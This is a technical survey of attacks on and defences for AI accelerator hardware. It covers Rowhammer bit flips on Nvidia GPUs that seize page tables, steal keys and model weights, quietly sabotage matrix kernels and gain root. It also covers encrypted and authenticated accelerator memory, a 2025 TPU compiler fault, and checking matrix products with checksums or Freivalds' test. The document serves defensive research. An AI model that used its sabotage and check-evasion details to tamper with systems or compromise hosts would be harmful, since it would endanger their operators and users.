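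Suppose an entry in a program's page table points to physical memory 40 MB from the start. In binary, 40 is 101000, and the second digit from the left is worth 16. If that 0 becomes a 1, the entry points to 56 MB instead, and the program can read and write whatever is there. If another page table is stored there, the program can edit it to give itself access to any part of the GPU's memory.

In *GPUBreach*, Lin, Yan and colleagues (2026) carried out this attack on an A6000, again with error correction off. They found 34 flips in six banks, nine of which were suitable. Finding a suitable flip took about three hours on average, and the attack then took less than 20 seconds.

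The researchers used the access to steal private keys from another program that was using Nvidia's cryptography library. Each key stayed in GPU memory for less than a millisecond, and they recovered 44 keys in 1,000 attempts. They also copied weights from a running language model, which stay in memory much longer.

*GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) reports that two other groups attacked GPU page tables in 2026. GDDRHammer produced about 95 bit flips per bank on an A6000 and gained control of the host when the IOMMU was off. GeForge gained the same control with only about two flips per bank.

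### One branch in the matrix library

An attacker with access to all of the GPU's memory can also rewrite kernels. The bit flip only provides this access, and the attacker then changes the code with an ordinary write.

The GPUBreach researchers chose cuBLAS, Nvidia's library of matrix kernels, which many models use for multiplication. They wanted to change a single branch instruction so that models still ran and returned valid-looking answers, but wrong ones. The library code they examined contained 5,436 branches. They spent 24 hours altering branches at random and found none that damaged every model. A more systematic search found one in less than two hours. They searched using AlexNet, and the same change also worked on four other image classifiers. It cut the accuracy of all five to about 0.1%:

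| Model | Accuracy before the change | Running time after the change |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 80% | 6.6% shorter |
| DenseNet161 | 77% | 2.9% shorter |
| VGG16 | 72% | 4.3% shorter |
| InceptionV3 | 70% | 6.6% shorter |
| AlexNet | 57% | 1.3% longer |

A branch can have this effect because matrix kernels use loops to add up products. Suppose a kernel should calculate 1×5 + 2×7 = 19, where 5 and 7 are weights. If the branch that sends it back for the second product is missing, the kernel stops after the first and returns 5, even though both weights are still correct in memory.

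The attack changes the code and leaves the weights intact, so a hash of the weights would match the original however often the owner checked it. A hash of the code would also match if the owner calculated it when the program loaded, before the attack. sNPU's check on a secure task's code has this limit, and an H100's attestation report doesn't cover kernels at all. The host doesn't resend a kernel for each launch, so a service that runs for weeks could use the altered copy the whole time.

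Hashing the code repeatedly while the service runs would be a better check, but users can't normally inspect the code in a GPU's memory. An attacker who can write anywhere in that memory might also tamper with a checking program that runs on the GPU.

Lin and colleagues call the attack stealthy, but anyone who tested the classifier on a few pictures with known answers would notice that nearly all the results were wrong. They might not suspect the matrix library, though, because the weights would pass every check and the running time would be within 7% of normal. An attacker could presumably look for a change that causes only occasional errors, which a short test might miss, but the researchers didn't try this. Checksums on the results could catch such errors without anyone inspecting the code.

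### Control of the host with the IOMMU on

The page tables on an Nvidia GPU can also point to the host's memory, so an attacker who controls them can reach all of it if the IOMMU is off. When the IOMMU is on, the GPU can reach only the memory that its driver has made available, such as the buffers where the GPU's management processor writes messages for the driver.

Lin and colleagues found that those buffers were enough. The driver trusts the messages because only privileged parts of the GPU are supposed to write them. In dozens of places, it uses a value from the GPU as a size or a position without checking whether it is reasonable. The researchers falsified one of these values, which made the driver write past the end of a buffer in the operating system kernel. From there they gained root access, which is full control of the system.

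The IOMMU worked as intended, since the GPU never accessed memory outside its permitted area. The weakness was in the driver. The researchers suggest that the driver treat everything from the GPU as untrusted and check it before use. They confirmed the weakness in driver versions from 545 to 580. They also reproduced this stage on two other GPUs by simulating the bit flip, because they found no real flips on those cards.

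The attack assumes that the attacker has learned some of the operating system's memory addresses by other means. But it doesn't need a second user on the GPU, so a workstation with a single owner is at risk if it runs an untrusted program that can use the GPU.

### Error-correcting memory

Nvidia responded to GPUHammer by urging customers to turn on error-correcting code (ECC), The Hacker News (2025) reported. The advice covered workstation and data centre GPUs from the Volta to Blackwell generations, according to TechSpot's *Nvidia workstation GPUs fall to first-ever GDDR6 Rowhammer bit-flip attack*.

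As on Groq's first chip, ECC usually relies on check bits that can correct one flipped bit in a block and detect two. The simplest code with these properties stores four copies of every bit, so that a 0 becomes 0000 and a 1 becomes 1111. Suppose the memory holds 0000:

| Flipped bits | Memory now holds | Nearest valid code | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 0100 | 0000 | The error is corrected |
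| Two | 0110 | 0000 and 1111 are equally near | The GPU reports an error it can't correct |
| Three | 0111 | 1111 | The GPU "corrects" the data to the wrong value |

Real codes get similar protection from far fewer check bits. On the A6000, the check bits take up about 6% of the memory. In machine learning tests, GPUHammer found that ECC made the card 3% to 10% slower. The lost memory and speed are one reason many systems leave ECC off. GPUBreach found two cloud providers that rented out such cards with ECC off by default.

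ECC would have stopped both attacks, because they relied on single bit flips. But it has to stop the first flip, because any instructions the attacker writes afterwards get valid check bits.

### More flips than ECC can correct

In August 2026 the Toronto group published GPUThor, which targets the weak rows about 6.6 times as intensively as GPUHammer did. It produces far more flips than any of the earlier attacks on the A6000, all measured with ECC off:

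| Attack | Average flips per bank |
|---|---|
| GPUHammer | 2.0 |
| GeForge | 2.2 |
| GPUBreach | 5.6 |
| GDDRHammer | 94.8 |
| GPUThor | 14,311 |

The number matters because ECC fails only when several flips fall in the same small block, which is apparently 16 bytes on these cards. A bank on the A6000 holds 128 MB, or about 8.4 million blocks. If a bank has just two flips and they fall at random, the chance that they share a block is one in 8.4 million. With n flips and B blocks, the expected number of pairs that share a block is about:

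n² ÷ 2B = 14,311² ÷ (2 × 8,388,608) ≈ 12

Lin and colleagues found an average of 13 such pairs per bank, close to this estimate. Across four workstation card models, from the RTX A4000 to the A6000, they found 387 blocks with two flips and two blocks with three. Both blocks with three flips were on the A5000, the most vulnerable card.

They then turned ECC on for the A6000. They had rented the other three cards from a cloud provider that didn't allow this. In four banks, they caused 94 errors that ECC detected but couldn't correct, and one triple flip that it "corrected" to the wrong value.

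Each detected error stops every program on the card until somebody resets it. The researchers caused about one error an hour, so a cloud server that takes 0.3 hours to return to service would be out of action for 0.3 ÷ 1.3, or about 23%, of the time. After 18 hours of the attack, the A6000 had used up its spare rows in one bank and flagged itself as eligible for replacement. A dishonest owner could use the attack to get a new card under warranty.

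Both kinds of error also allowed the researchers to take control of the host:

- After the triple flip, the GPU kept running as though nothing had happened. They could then use the GPUBreach method and gain root access even with the IOMMU on.
- After a double flip, the GPU took about 10 milliseconds to stop its programs. During that time the attacker's program could still use the corrupted page table. This was long enough to gain root access with the IOMMU off, but the researchers did not achieve it with the IOMMU on.

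Finding usable bit flips without setting off the card's defences took about four days. The attack on the GPU's memory then took less than two minutes. With ECC off, the whole process took just over a minute.

The evidence against ECC and an IOMMU as a combined defence therefore comes from one triple flip on one card. The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* reports that the attack gained root access on all four types of card with ECC on, but the researchers tested this only on the A6000. The A5000 might well be easier to attack, since it had triple flips in two of the four banks tested.

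### Nvidia's new advice

OSG (2026), which coordinates shared computing for researchers, summarises a new security notice that Nvidia issued on 21 August 2026. Nvidia still recommends turning on ECC but says it isn't a complete defence. It also advises customers to turn on the IOMMU and confirm that it is working, review who shares each GPU, and use data centre products where they need more assurance. A driver update can't fully solve the problem because the weakness is in the memory hardware.

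Nvidia also says that a properly configured IOMMU can block or substantially limit the attack on the host. The double-flip attack supports this, since it gained root access only with the IOMMU off. The triple-flip attack shows that the IOMMU doesn't block every attack while the driver trusts what the GPU writes.

The notice also recommends monitoring memory errors and unexpected resets. This should often reveal an attack, since an attacker usually causes many correctable errors while searching for a useful one. Triple flips also appear in the records, but as successful corrections, so a sudden rise in corrected errors could be the only warning that data has changed. Lin and colleagues caution that the counter becomes unreliable after a few thousand errors.

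### Data centre GPUs with HBM

Large models usually run on data centre GPUs with HBM, and none of the Toronto studies flipped a bit on one. GPUHammer found no flips on the A100, and GPUThor found none on the A30, which also has HBM, or on several newer cards with GDDR memory. According to CyberInsider (2026), Nvidia also says that the GPUThor patterns caused no flips on the GDDR6X and HBM2e devices tested.

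These results are encouraging but limited. The A100 test used the much weaker attack from 2025, and the A30 test covered 1 GB of memory. Neither study reports testing an H100 or any of its successors, the Blackwell data centre GPUs.

HBM is also vulnerable in principle. The GPUHammer paper cites laboratory tests in which HBM2 chips began to show flips after about 20,000 activations. The A100 and later data centre GPUs also correct single flips inside the memory chips, so the researchers may have been unable to see some flips. This correction makes an attack harder, but three flips in one block could still produce a wrong value without an error report.

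The A100 can also limit an uncorrectable error to the program that encountered it, which makes it harder for an attacker to crash other users' work. Lin and colleagues warn that this wouldn't stop an attack based on a triple flip. Such an attack would require a triple flip in HBM, where none of these studies produced a visible flip, but some news coverage took the warning to mean that GPUThor can already take over an A100.

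The risk also depends on how a data centre shares its GPUs. Nvidia's protected mode gives each GPU to a single customer, and another option divides a GPU's memory into separate parts for different customers. According to GPUHammer, both arrangements should prevent one customer from flipping bits in another's data. It is unknown whether a customer could still use GPUBreach to attack the host in either arrangement.

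### Stopping the flips or detecting them

Better memory chips could count how often each row activates and refresh its neighbours before any bit flips. This would protect weights, page tables and kernels, but it can't be added to cards already in use. Stronger error correction could handle more flips per block, but it would use more memory and bandwidth.

Nvidia could make the page table attack much harder on existing cards by changing the driver to keep page tables physically away from users' data. Lin and colleagues also suggest limiting the use of small memory pages, so the attack would need much more memory, but this could make some transfers between the GPU and the host take up to 256 times as long. Neither change would stop an attacker from damaging another user's model weights directly.

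Another option is to store a message authentication code with each page table entry. Like ECC's check bits, this is a short value calculated from the data, but the calculation uses a secret key. Three flips can make one valid ECC block look like another, whereas random flips have almost no chance of producing a valid authentication code. The GPU could then refuse to use a corrupted entry, however many of its bits had changed. Protecting weights and kernels this way would require codes for far more of the memory, and the GPU would have to check them as it read the data.

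## Protected accelerator designs: using the fixed schedule to guard memory

If a chip stored an authentication code with every block of its memory, it could detect a Rowhammer bit flip in a weight, a page table or a kernel. Some ordinary processors already do this, but on an accelerator the bookkeeping can add a third or more to the memory traffic. Since 2020 researchers have published several accelerator designs that avoid most of this extra traffic. They rely on a fixed schedule, which lets the chip calculate when it last wrote each block instead of looking it up.

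Most of these designs are for accelerators with separate memory chips, whereas the H100's protection relies on having its memory inside the package.

### Encryption, tags and versions

To hide a block of data, the chip takes the block's address and a version number, which changes each time the chip writes there. It encrypts the two together to produce a string of random-looking bits, the pad:

pad = AES(key; address, version)

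stored data = data ⊕ pad

AES is a standard cipher. XOR (⊕) flips each data bit where the pad has a 1, and applying the same pad again restores the data. The chip can calculate the pad while the data is still arriving from memory, so decryption adds little delay.

The version matters because using a pad twice can expose the data. Suppose the chip writes 0110 to an address and later writes 0011 there, both with the pad 1010. The memory holds first 1100 and then 1001. An attacker who combines the two gets 1100 ⊕ 1001 = 0101, which is also 0110 ⊕ 0011. The pad cancels out, so an attacker who knows one value can calculate the other. A new version for each write prevents this. It also makes the same value look different in memory each time, so an attacker can't match repeated values as the TEE.fail researchers did.

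Encryption alone doesn't stop tampering. If someone flips a bit of the stored data, the same bit flips in the decrypted data, so an attacker could ruin a weight without being able to read it. The chip therefore also stores a message authentication code, or tag:

tag = H(key; stored data, address, version)

When the chip reads the block, it recalculates the tag and compares the result with the stored tag. Including the address in the calculation stops an attacker from moving a valid block elsewhere, and including the version stops a replay, in which the attacker puts back an old block with its old tag.

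### Why ordinary processors need a tree

An ordinary processor can't predict which blocks a program will write, so it has to store a version number for each one. Intel's SGX used 7 bytes for every 64-byte block, or 11% extra. For 16 GB of memory, the version numbers would take 1.75 GB. That is far more than fits on the chip, so they have to go in external memory, where an attacker could restore an old version number along with the old data and tag.

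Processors prevent replay with a tree of version numbers. The processor puts the versions in groups, often of eight, and gives each group its own version and tag. It groups those versions in the same way, level by level, and keeps the top of the tree on the chip, where an attacker can't reach it. To replay one block, the attacker would have to replay every level above it, including the top. *MgX* (Hua, Umar and colleagues, 2020) compares its design with a tree that needs four levels for 128 MB of memory, five for 1 GB and six for 8 GB.

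A cache of recent versions helps an ordinary program, which often returns to the same data. A neural network mostly streams through its data, so the cache has usually dropped a version by the time the chip needs it again. In *MGX*, the final version of the same work, Hua, Umar and colleagues (2022) simulated a tree on two accelerators, one modelled on the first TPU and the other on a phone chip. Memory traffic rose by about 36% for inference and 40% for training, and programs took 28% longer on average. Overheads like these help explain why Intel dropped the tree on its servers.

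### Calculating the version

In MGX, the kernel runs on a small control processor inside the accelerator and supplies the version number for every read and write. It can do this because the compiler has already scheduled when the chip will write each tile of a table.

Suppose a tile of the result holds a single number, which the chip calculates in two iterations as 1×5 + 2×7 = 19. The last version number used for the tile's address was 7.

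| Step | Chip reads | Chip writes |
|---|---|---|
| Iteration 1 | Inputs only | 5, with version 8 |
| Iteration 2 | 5, expecting version 8 | 5 + 14 = 19, with version 9 |
| Next layer | 19, expecting version 9 | Its own output |

Suppose an attacker copies the encrypted 5 and its tag after the first iteration and puts them back after the second. Without versions, the old tag would still be valid, and the next layer would use 5 instead of 19. But the chip recalculates the tag with the version the kernel expects, which is 9. The result differs from the old tag, so the chip detects the replay.

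All the tiles of a result can share one version number if the chip writes to each address only once under that number. The tiles have different addresses, so their pads also differ, and one version number can therefore cover thousands of blocks.

If each layer writes its output once, the version can simply combine the number of the input with the number of the layer. The 2020 preprint uses 56 bits for the input and 8 for the layer, so layer 3 of input 1,000 has the version:

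1,000 × 256 + 3 = 256,003.

For the next input, the same layer has version 256,259. At 1,000 inputs a second, the chip could run for more than two million years before it needed a new key. The weights' version stays the same during inference and increases by one with each update during training.

The versions don't have to be secret, but an attacker must not be able to change them. The versions for a 127-layer network take up about 1 KB, which easily fits on the chip, so the tree is no longer necessary. *SoftVN* (2022) applies the idea to ordinary processors, where software supplies versions for large data structures with simple access patterns.

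### What the tags still cost

The tags have to stay in external memory because there are so many of them. A tag is typically 8 bytes long, so the overhead depends on how much data it covers:

| Data covered by one tag | Overhead |
|---|---|
| 64 bytes | 8 ÷ 64 = 12.5% |
| 512 bytes | 8 ÷ 512 ≈ 1.6% |
| 4,096 bytes | 8 ÷ 4,096 ≈ 0.2% |

Larger blocks help only if the chip uses all the data in them. The chip needs the complete block to check its tag, so a program that needed 64 bytes from a 4,096-byte tile would have to read 64 times as much. MGX uses 512-byte blocks for most data but 64-byte blocks for embedding tables, because lookups in those tables are short and scattered.

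MGX slowed inference by 3.2% on average and training by 4.7%. Most of the improvement came from calculating the version numbers. That change alone left slowdowns of 8% for inference and 12% for training, compared with 16% and 20% for larger blocks alone. The 2020 preprint had reported a slowdown of less than 1%, but for a much smaller accelerator that probably put less load on its memory.

*SeDA* (Xuan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reduces the overhead further by combining all the tags in a layer into one with XOR. Because the order of the tags doesn't affect the result, SeDA includes each block's position in its tag to prevent an attacker from swapping two blocks unnoticed. In simulations of a server chip and a phone chip, it added at most 0.12% to memory traffic and less than 1% to running time. In the same simulations, MGX's slowdown was 4.3% and 2.9%, close to its designers' own figure.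 But SeDA can't finish checking a layer until the chip has read all of it, so the chip may already have computed with altered data. The chip would have to hold back the answer until the check was complete.

SeDA also uses fewer encryption circuits, and this looks less safe. AES produces 16 bytes of pad at a time, so a 64-byte block needs four pads. SeDA calculates one and derives the others by combining it with AES's round keys, which the cipher generates from its main key. As a result, the differences between the four pads are the same in every block. An attacker who knew the contents of one block could calculate those differences. Knowing 16 bytes of any other block, such as a run of zeros, would then be enough to work out the rest of it. SeDA's designers introduced the round keys to prevent a very similar attack.

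Their 2026 successor, *Towards Secure and Efficient DNN Accelerators via Hardware-Software Co-Design* (Xuan, Xuan and colleagues), still derives its pads from round keys. It reports 12.3% higher speed and 87.6% better energy efficiency than earlier protected designs.

### Protecting the schedule itself

Because MGX's versions come from the schedule, an attacker who could alter its kernel could make it reuse a version, and with it a pad. MGX therefore includes a hash of the kernel in its attestation report and runs the kernel from on-chip memory, where tampering with external memory can't affect it. The user also has to trust a trusted execution environment on the host, which prepares the input and forwards the kernel.

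*TNPU* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2022) is for accelerators that share a chip and memory with the main processor. Software in a protected enclave on the processor keeps a table of version numbers and adds the right one to every instruction that copies data to or from the accelerator. The table averages 1.3 KB and sits in a 128 MB region that still has a conventional tree. The accelerator's data is outside that region and needs no tree. The enclave's attestation covers the software that issues the instructions. TNPU also records which enclave owns each page of memory, which should stop one program from using the accelerator to read another's data.

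TNPU uses versions in the tags but not in the encryption, so the model's data, but not the version table, has the weakness behind TEE.fail. TNPU stores a tag for every 64 bytes. In simulations, it slowed a small accelerator by 9.0% and a larger one by 8.6%, while a tree-based design slowed them by 21.1% and 17.3%.

*GuardNN* (Hua, Umar and colleagues, 2020) assumes that the user can't trust the host at all. The host may send any instructions in any order, but none of them makes the accelerator output private data unencrypted. The accelerator counts its own writes, so the host can't make it reuse a pad. The host supplies the version number only for reading intermediate results. If it gives version 8 instead of 9, the accelerator decrypts the data into nonsense and computes with it. The answer will be wrong, but the host learns nothing from it, because the accelerator encrypts every answer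 for the user.

GuardNN can therefore keep data secret without storing any tags, but someone could still alter a weight and make the answer wrong. A user who needs correct answers can turn on tags and ask for a signed report. For the report, the accelerator hashes every instruction it executes, along with the input, weights and output. To check the report, the user has to know which instructions the model should produce, for instance by compiling it independently. The H100's attestation report doesn't include these hashes.

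The GuardNN prototype ran on a programmable chip and encrypted data without using tags, which slowed it by at most 3.1%. The researchers simulated the version with tags. The paper's text gives its overhead for inference as 1.05%, but the table gives a running time of 1.05 times the original, which is an overhead of 5%. Signing each answer took 4.8 milliseconds on the prototype's small controller, longer than the roughly 4 milliseconds that the fastest 8-bit configuration took to classify an image with AlexNet.

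### Graphcore's chip

Graphcore and Microsoft Research built their design into a manufactured accelerator, the GC200, while the other designs exist as simulations or prototypes. *Confidential Machine Learning within Graphcore IPUs* (Vaswani, Volos and colleagues, 2022) describes the protection, which takes up less than 1% of the chip. The GC200 has 1,472 small cores, with about 900 MB of on-chip memory in total. Intermediate results can stay in that memory, so the design protects the traffic to and from the host.

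The compiler divides code and data into frames of up to 1,024 bytes. Each frame starts with a 16-byte identifier and ends with a 16-byte tag, an overhead of about 3%. The identifier serves the same purpose as a version number and records the data's type, its stream and its position in that stream. If the host resends frame 41 when frame 42 is due, the tag is valid but the identifier is wrong, so the core raises a security exception.

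Each core's compiled program arrives in the same kind of frames. It fixes all the calculations and data transfers, so the host can delay the job but can't choose what runs next. Users have to trust the compiler to translate the model correctly. If several organisations train a model together, each can compile it and check that they all get the same program.

In the full design, the chip also hashes the loaded program and compares the hash with the one in the job description that everyone approved. The prototype omits this check. The tags still show that the program came from someone with the model developer's key, but a dishonest developer could presumably load a program that the data owners hadn't approved.

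The abstract reports an overhead of less than 5%, but this holds only for the larger training jobs. The largest took 1,123 seconds instead of 1,089, or 3% longer. The smallest lost 58%. Setting up the encryption engines took almost all the extra time, which the researchers expect to reduce with better firmware. They ran the tests on one accelerator at a reduced clock speed.

The prototype also has gaps that someone with a probe could exploit. The security chip that holds the keys is separate from the accelerator, and the links between accelerators are not encrypted. The researchers say later versions could fix both.

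### Starting a language model

*SecNPU* (Peng, Yang and colleagues, 2025) deals with a delay when a protected language model starts. The processor and the accelerator use different addresses, and the compiler rearranges the weights as they move between the two. Because a tag depends on the address, the processor's tags would become invalid, and the accelerator would have to make new ones.

SecNPU's accelerator keeps a small table of the blocks' original addresses. For example, if it stores six 1 MB blocks in the order 1, 5, 3, 2, 6, 4, the table shows that block 3 originally began 2 MB after the start of block 1. When the accelerator reads block 3, it can use that address to check the processor's tag.

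SecNPU also sends the security data while the model processes the prompt and postpones the checks. It starts 1.61 times as fast as a design that depends on the processor for this work, and generates output 1.22 to 1.51 times as fast as other protected designs. These comparisons don't measure how much slower SecNPU is than an unprotected chip.

The table compares all seven designs. Their costs come from different models and chips, so small differences between them mean little.

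| Design | What it protects | Whom the user trusts | Check on instructions | Evidence and cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GuardNN | Data; correctness is optional | The accelerator | Signed hash of every instruction | Prototype, encryption only: up to 3.1%; simulated with tags: about 5% |
| MGX | Data and correctness | The accelerator and protected software on the host | Hash of the kernel in the attestation report | Simulated: 3.2% for inference, 4.7% for training |
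| TNPU | Data and correctness | The processor chip and enclave software | Attestation of the software that issues them | Simulated: about 9% |
| Graphcore | Code, data and correctness | The accelerator, its security chip and the compiler | Tagged frames; the prototype lacks the final hash | Manufactured chip: 3% to 58% |
| SeDA | Data and correctness | The accelerator | None described | Simulated: under 1% |
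| SeDA's successor | Data and correctness | The accelerator | Concentrates on data | Simulated: 12.3% faster than earlier protected designs |
| SecNPU | Inputs, weights and correctness | The processor and accelerator | Concentrates on data | Circuit design and simulation: 1.22 to 1.51 times as fast as other protected designs |

### When the work depends on the data

In some models, which calculations run depends on the input, so the compiler can't know the whole schedule in advance. MGX can still handle these models, even if the chip reads in any order and skips some writes, as long as it never writes to an address twice with the same version number or reads an address after skipping a write to it. Hua and colleagues emulated this case in software with pruning, in which a network leaves out calculations that hardly matter for a particular input.

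Their benchmarks don't include a mixture-of-experts model, but the same rule should apply. Suppose a layer has four experts and only the second and fourth run, writing their outputs with version 9. The other two outputs still have version 8 from the previous word. If the next layer read all four with version 9, two of the checks would fail, so the chip would have to keep a record of which experts had run.

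A language model's attention cache is another awkward case, because it grows with every word the model reads or writes. The largest language model in the MGX tests was BERT, which processes a whole text at once and has no such cache. Suppose each word adds 512 bytes to a layer's cache and each tag covers a block of 4,096 bytes. Eight words then share a block, and the chip has to update the block's tag eight times as the block fills. The block's version number could be the number of words in it so far. After 19 words, the first two blocks are full and the third is at version 3.

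The chip could calculate the version number from the length of the conversation, even though the compiler couldn't predict that length. But when a conversation ends, a busy server gives its memory to another conversation. The version number would then also need to include a conversation number, or the new conversation could reuse the old encryption pads. A server that constantly moves memory between users would need a larger table, which would make the scheme somewhat more complex.

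### Shared chips and side channels

Graphcore gives the whole chip to one job and clears its memory before the next. This prevents other jobs from spying on it by sharing the chip, but it wastes capacity if the job is small. GuardNN clears the accelerator's keys and counters for each new session. On the prototype, agreeing on new keys and loading VGG's weights took about 66 milliseconds, so frequent switching between users would be slow. The TNPU simulations used up to three accelerators on a chip, all running the same model.

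None of these designs fully hides a model's architecture, because the addresses stay visible. GuardNN treats the architecture as public and keeps addresses and timing independent of the inputs and weights, which rules out the kind of pruning MGX allows. With one of the pruning methods tested for MGX, the number of memory accesses per image ranged from 1.94 to 2.24 million, so anyone who counted them could learn something about the image. Graphcore's chip reveals less because intermediate results don't leave it, but an observer can still measure its traffic with the host.

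The designers also leave power and electromagnetic attacks to other defences. A chip must decrypt the weights before multiplying by them, so the methods that recovered weights from small Jetson computers could still work.

Tags can't detect a mistake inside the chip either. If a multiplier is faulty or the compiler chose the wrong operation, the chip encrypts and tags the wrong result like any other, and every later check succeeds.

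## Checking that the right computation ran: the 2025 TPU compiler fault and verification by recomputation

In August 2025, a fault in the TPU compiler made some answers from Claude, Anthropic's language model, worse. No encryption or tag could have caught the fault, because nobody had tampered with the chips or the program. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* explained it that September.

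### The most likely token disappears

A language model calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary, then picks one at random according to those probabilities. To avoid nonsense, Anthropic's software considers only the most likely tokens, whose probabilities together reach a threshold such as 0.99. Finding these tokens requires sorting the probabilities. Because each model runs on tens of chips or more, the sort involves all of the model's chips.

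To save time, the software used an approximate version of top-k, an operation that finds the k largest numbers in a list. Suppose five tokens have probabilities of 0.60, 0.25, 0.10, 0.03 and 0.02, and k is 4. The approximate version might return 0.02 instead of 0.03, which hardly matters. But the compiler fault sometimes made it return completely wrong results, which could leave out the 0.60.

The 2025 compiler fault can be traced to a different problem, which Anthropic found in December 2024. The company's TPU software sometimes dropped the most likely token at temperature zero, the setting at which a model should always choose that token. The models calculated probabilities in bf16, a 16-bit number format, but the TPU's vector engine works in 32 bits. By default, the compiler may convert some operations to 32 bits to make them faster, so two operations could rank different tokens as most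 likely.

In a simplified example, the most likely token has a probability of 0.4003. Near that value, bf16 can store only multiples of 1/512, so one operation rounds the probability to 205/512, or about 0.4004, and records that as the highest probability. A second operation keeps only tokens whose probability is at least the recorded value. But it works in 32 bits, where the token's probability is still 0.4003, so it discards the most likely token.

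Anthropic's engineers added a workaround. In late August 2025 they rewrote the code to remove the mismatch and took out the workaround because they thought they no longer needed it. But the workaround had also been hiding the fault in approximate top-k.

The fault appeared only with certain batch sizes and model configurations. It could appear or disappear depending on which operations ran before or after top-k, or on whether debugging tools were on. The same prompt might work once and fail the next time. Anthropic confirmed that the fault affected Claude Haiku 3.5 and believed it could have affected some requests to two other models, but didn't say how many answers it corrupted.

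Anthropic had run benchmarks and tried the change on a small group of servers first. These tests missed the problem partly because Claude often recovers from a single bad token. Privacy rules also limited which conversations the engineers could read. Two unrelated bugs made users' complaints harder to interpret. One sent 16% of Claude Sonnet 4's requests to the wrong servers in its worst hour, and the other put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers.

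The engineers reversed the change on Haiku 3.5 on 4 September and on Claude Opus 3 on 12 September. They reversed it on Sonnet 4 too, as a precaution, although they couldn't reproduce the fault there. They then switched to exact top-k, which was no longer as slow as it had been, and moved some more operations to 32-bit precision. They also worked with the compiler's developers on a fix for the fault itself.

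The instruction stream was authentic throughout, so attestation could have confirmed that the chips and firmware were genuine without revealing the fault. Exact timing would not have revealed it either, because a chip like Groq's would have run the wrong instructions on schedule. Catching this kind of fault requires checking the results.

### Adding up rows and columns

Matrix multiplication is unusually easy to check. Suppose a chip multiplies A, with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), by B, with rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The correct product C has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), so its columns add up to 62 and 72. A checker can work out these totals without C by adding up the columns of A, which gives (4, 6), and multiplying the result by B:

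4 × 5 + 6 × 7 = 62

4 × 6 + 6 × 8 = 72

If a faulty multiplier produced 51 instead of 50, the second column would add up to 73 instead of 72. The checker can calculate in a similar way that the rows should add up to 41 and 93, but the second would now add up to 94. The error must therefore be in the second row and second column, and the checker can subtract 1 to correct it.

These checksums work well against accidental errors, which rarely cancel out, but a saboteur can choose errors that cancel. For example, a table with rows (20, 21) and (42, 51) has four wrong entries, but its columns still add up to 62 and 72 and its rows to 41 and 93.

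Checksums also take time. *V-ABFT* (2026) reports an average slowdown of 11.98% on Huawei's Ascend accelerators. *Not All Errors Are Equal* (2026) notes that checksums need extra memory accesses, and language models already spend much of their time waiting for memory when they generate text. The paper's method therefore protects only selected multiplications.

### Freivalds' random vector

The computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds devised a test that a saboteur can't prepare for. The checker picks a random list r of zeros and ones, then compares A(Br) with Cr. If C is correct, the two always match. For the saboteur's table, there are four possible lists:

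| r | A(Br) | Saboteur's table times r | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | Passes |
| (1, 0) | (19, 43) | (20, 42) | Caught |
| (0, 1) | (22, 50) | (21, 51) | Caught |
| (1, 1) | (41, 93) | (41, 93) | Passes |

The last line is the row checksum. An ordinary checksum uses this list every time, which is why the saboteur could defeat it.

A wrong table passes one round with probability at most 1/2, whatever its size. Let D be the difference between AB and C. If C is wrong, some row of D contains a nonzero number, and the test can pass only if that row multiplied by r gives zero. With the other entries of r fixed, changing the entry that multiplies the nonzero number from 0 to 1 changes the total, so at most one of the two choices gives zero.

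Each new random list halves the chance that a wrong table passes, so one passes 20 rounds less than once in a million attempts. Choosing the entries of r from more than two numbers makes each round more likely to catch a wrong table. For exact arithmetic in a finite field, a number system with a fixed number of elements, *Maverick* (2026) gives the upper limit on the chance that a wrong table passes a round as one divided by the number of elements.

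The test needs three multiplications of a table by a list: Br, A(Br) and Cr. For tables of 4,096 by 4,096, counting multiplications and additions, this takes:

3 × 2 × 4,096² ≈ 0.1 billion operations.

The full multiplication takes:

2 × 4,096³ ≈ 137 billion operations.

Twenty rounds would therefore add about 1.5% to the arithmetic. The real overhead can be higher, because multiplying a table by a single list leaves most of a matrix unit idle. *Kernel Contracts* (2026) ran ten rounds on three types of chip. For tables of at least 16,384 by 16,384, running the rounds one after another added 3% to 12%, compared with the estimate of about 0.2% from the operation count. Combining the ten lists into one narrow table made the test six to seven times faster on an H100.

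*Maverick* points out that the test saves no computation when the original work was multiplying a table by a single list. Most layers do this when a language model generates text for one user at a time. If the operator may be dishonest, the checker must choose r after receiving C, because an operator who knew r in advance could prepare errors that cancel out for it.

### What rounding hides

Both tests assume exact arithmetic, but neural networks round their numbers. Suppose a column of C has 4,096 numbers of about 50. At this size, bf16 rounds to the nearest 0.25, which typically changes each number by about 0.07. Some of these changes cancel out, so the total is typically off by about:

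√4,096 × 0.07 = 64 × 0.07 ≈ 4.5.

A checker that has only the rounded numbers must accept differences of this size to avoid rejecting correct results, so it would miss a single number that was wrong by 1. *V-ABFT* describes setting the threshold for acceptable differences as the main difficulty with checksums, and bf16's rounding errors can be 65,536 times as large as those of 32-bit numbers. Freivalds' test also needs a threshold, so repeating it no longer guarantees that it will find small errors. *Gaussian Variant of Freivalds' Algorithm for Efficient and Reliable Matrix Product Verification* (2017) found that the chance of missing an error depends on the error's size and the number format.

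Neither test would have caught the top-k fault. Top-k compares numbers rather than multiplying them, so every matrix product could have been correct even when top-k dropped the most probable token. A separate check could find the largest probability in the full list and confirm that top-k had returned it. But someone would have had to think of that check in advance, and the same mismatch between 16 and 32 bits could have affected it.

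### Silent errors in training

A chip can also give wrong answers when its program is correct. *TrainSDC* (2026) describes silent data corruption, in which a hardware fault produces a wrong result without any error signal. In 2023 Google's Gemini team estimated that such events could affect training every one to two weeks. At that rate, a three-month run would have between 6 and 13 such events. More chips and longer runs increase the risk, so the number could be higher for today's largest models.

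*TrainSDC* reports that some large errors fade as training continues, while others keep affecting later updates and permanently damage the model, so the most visible errors aren't always the most harmful.

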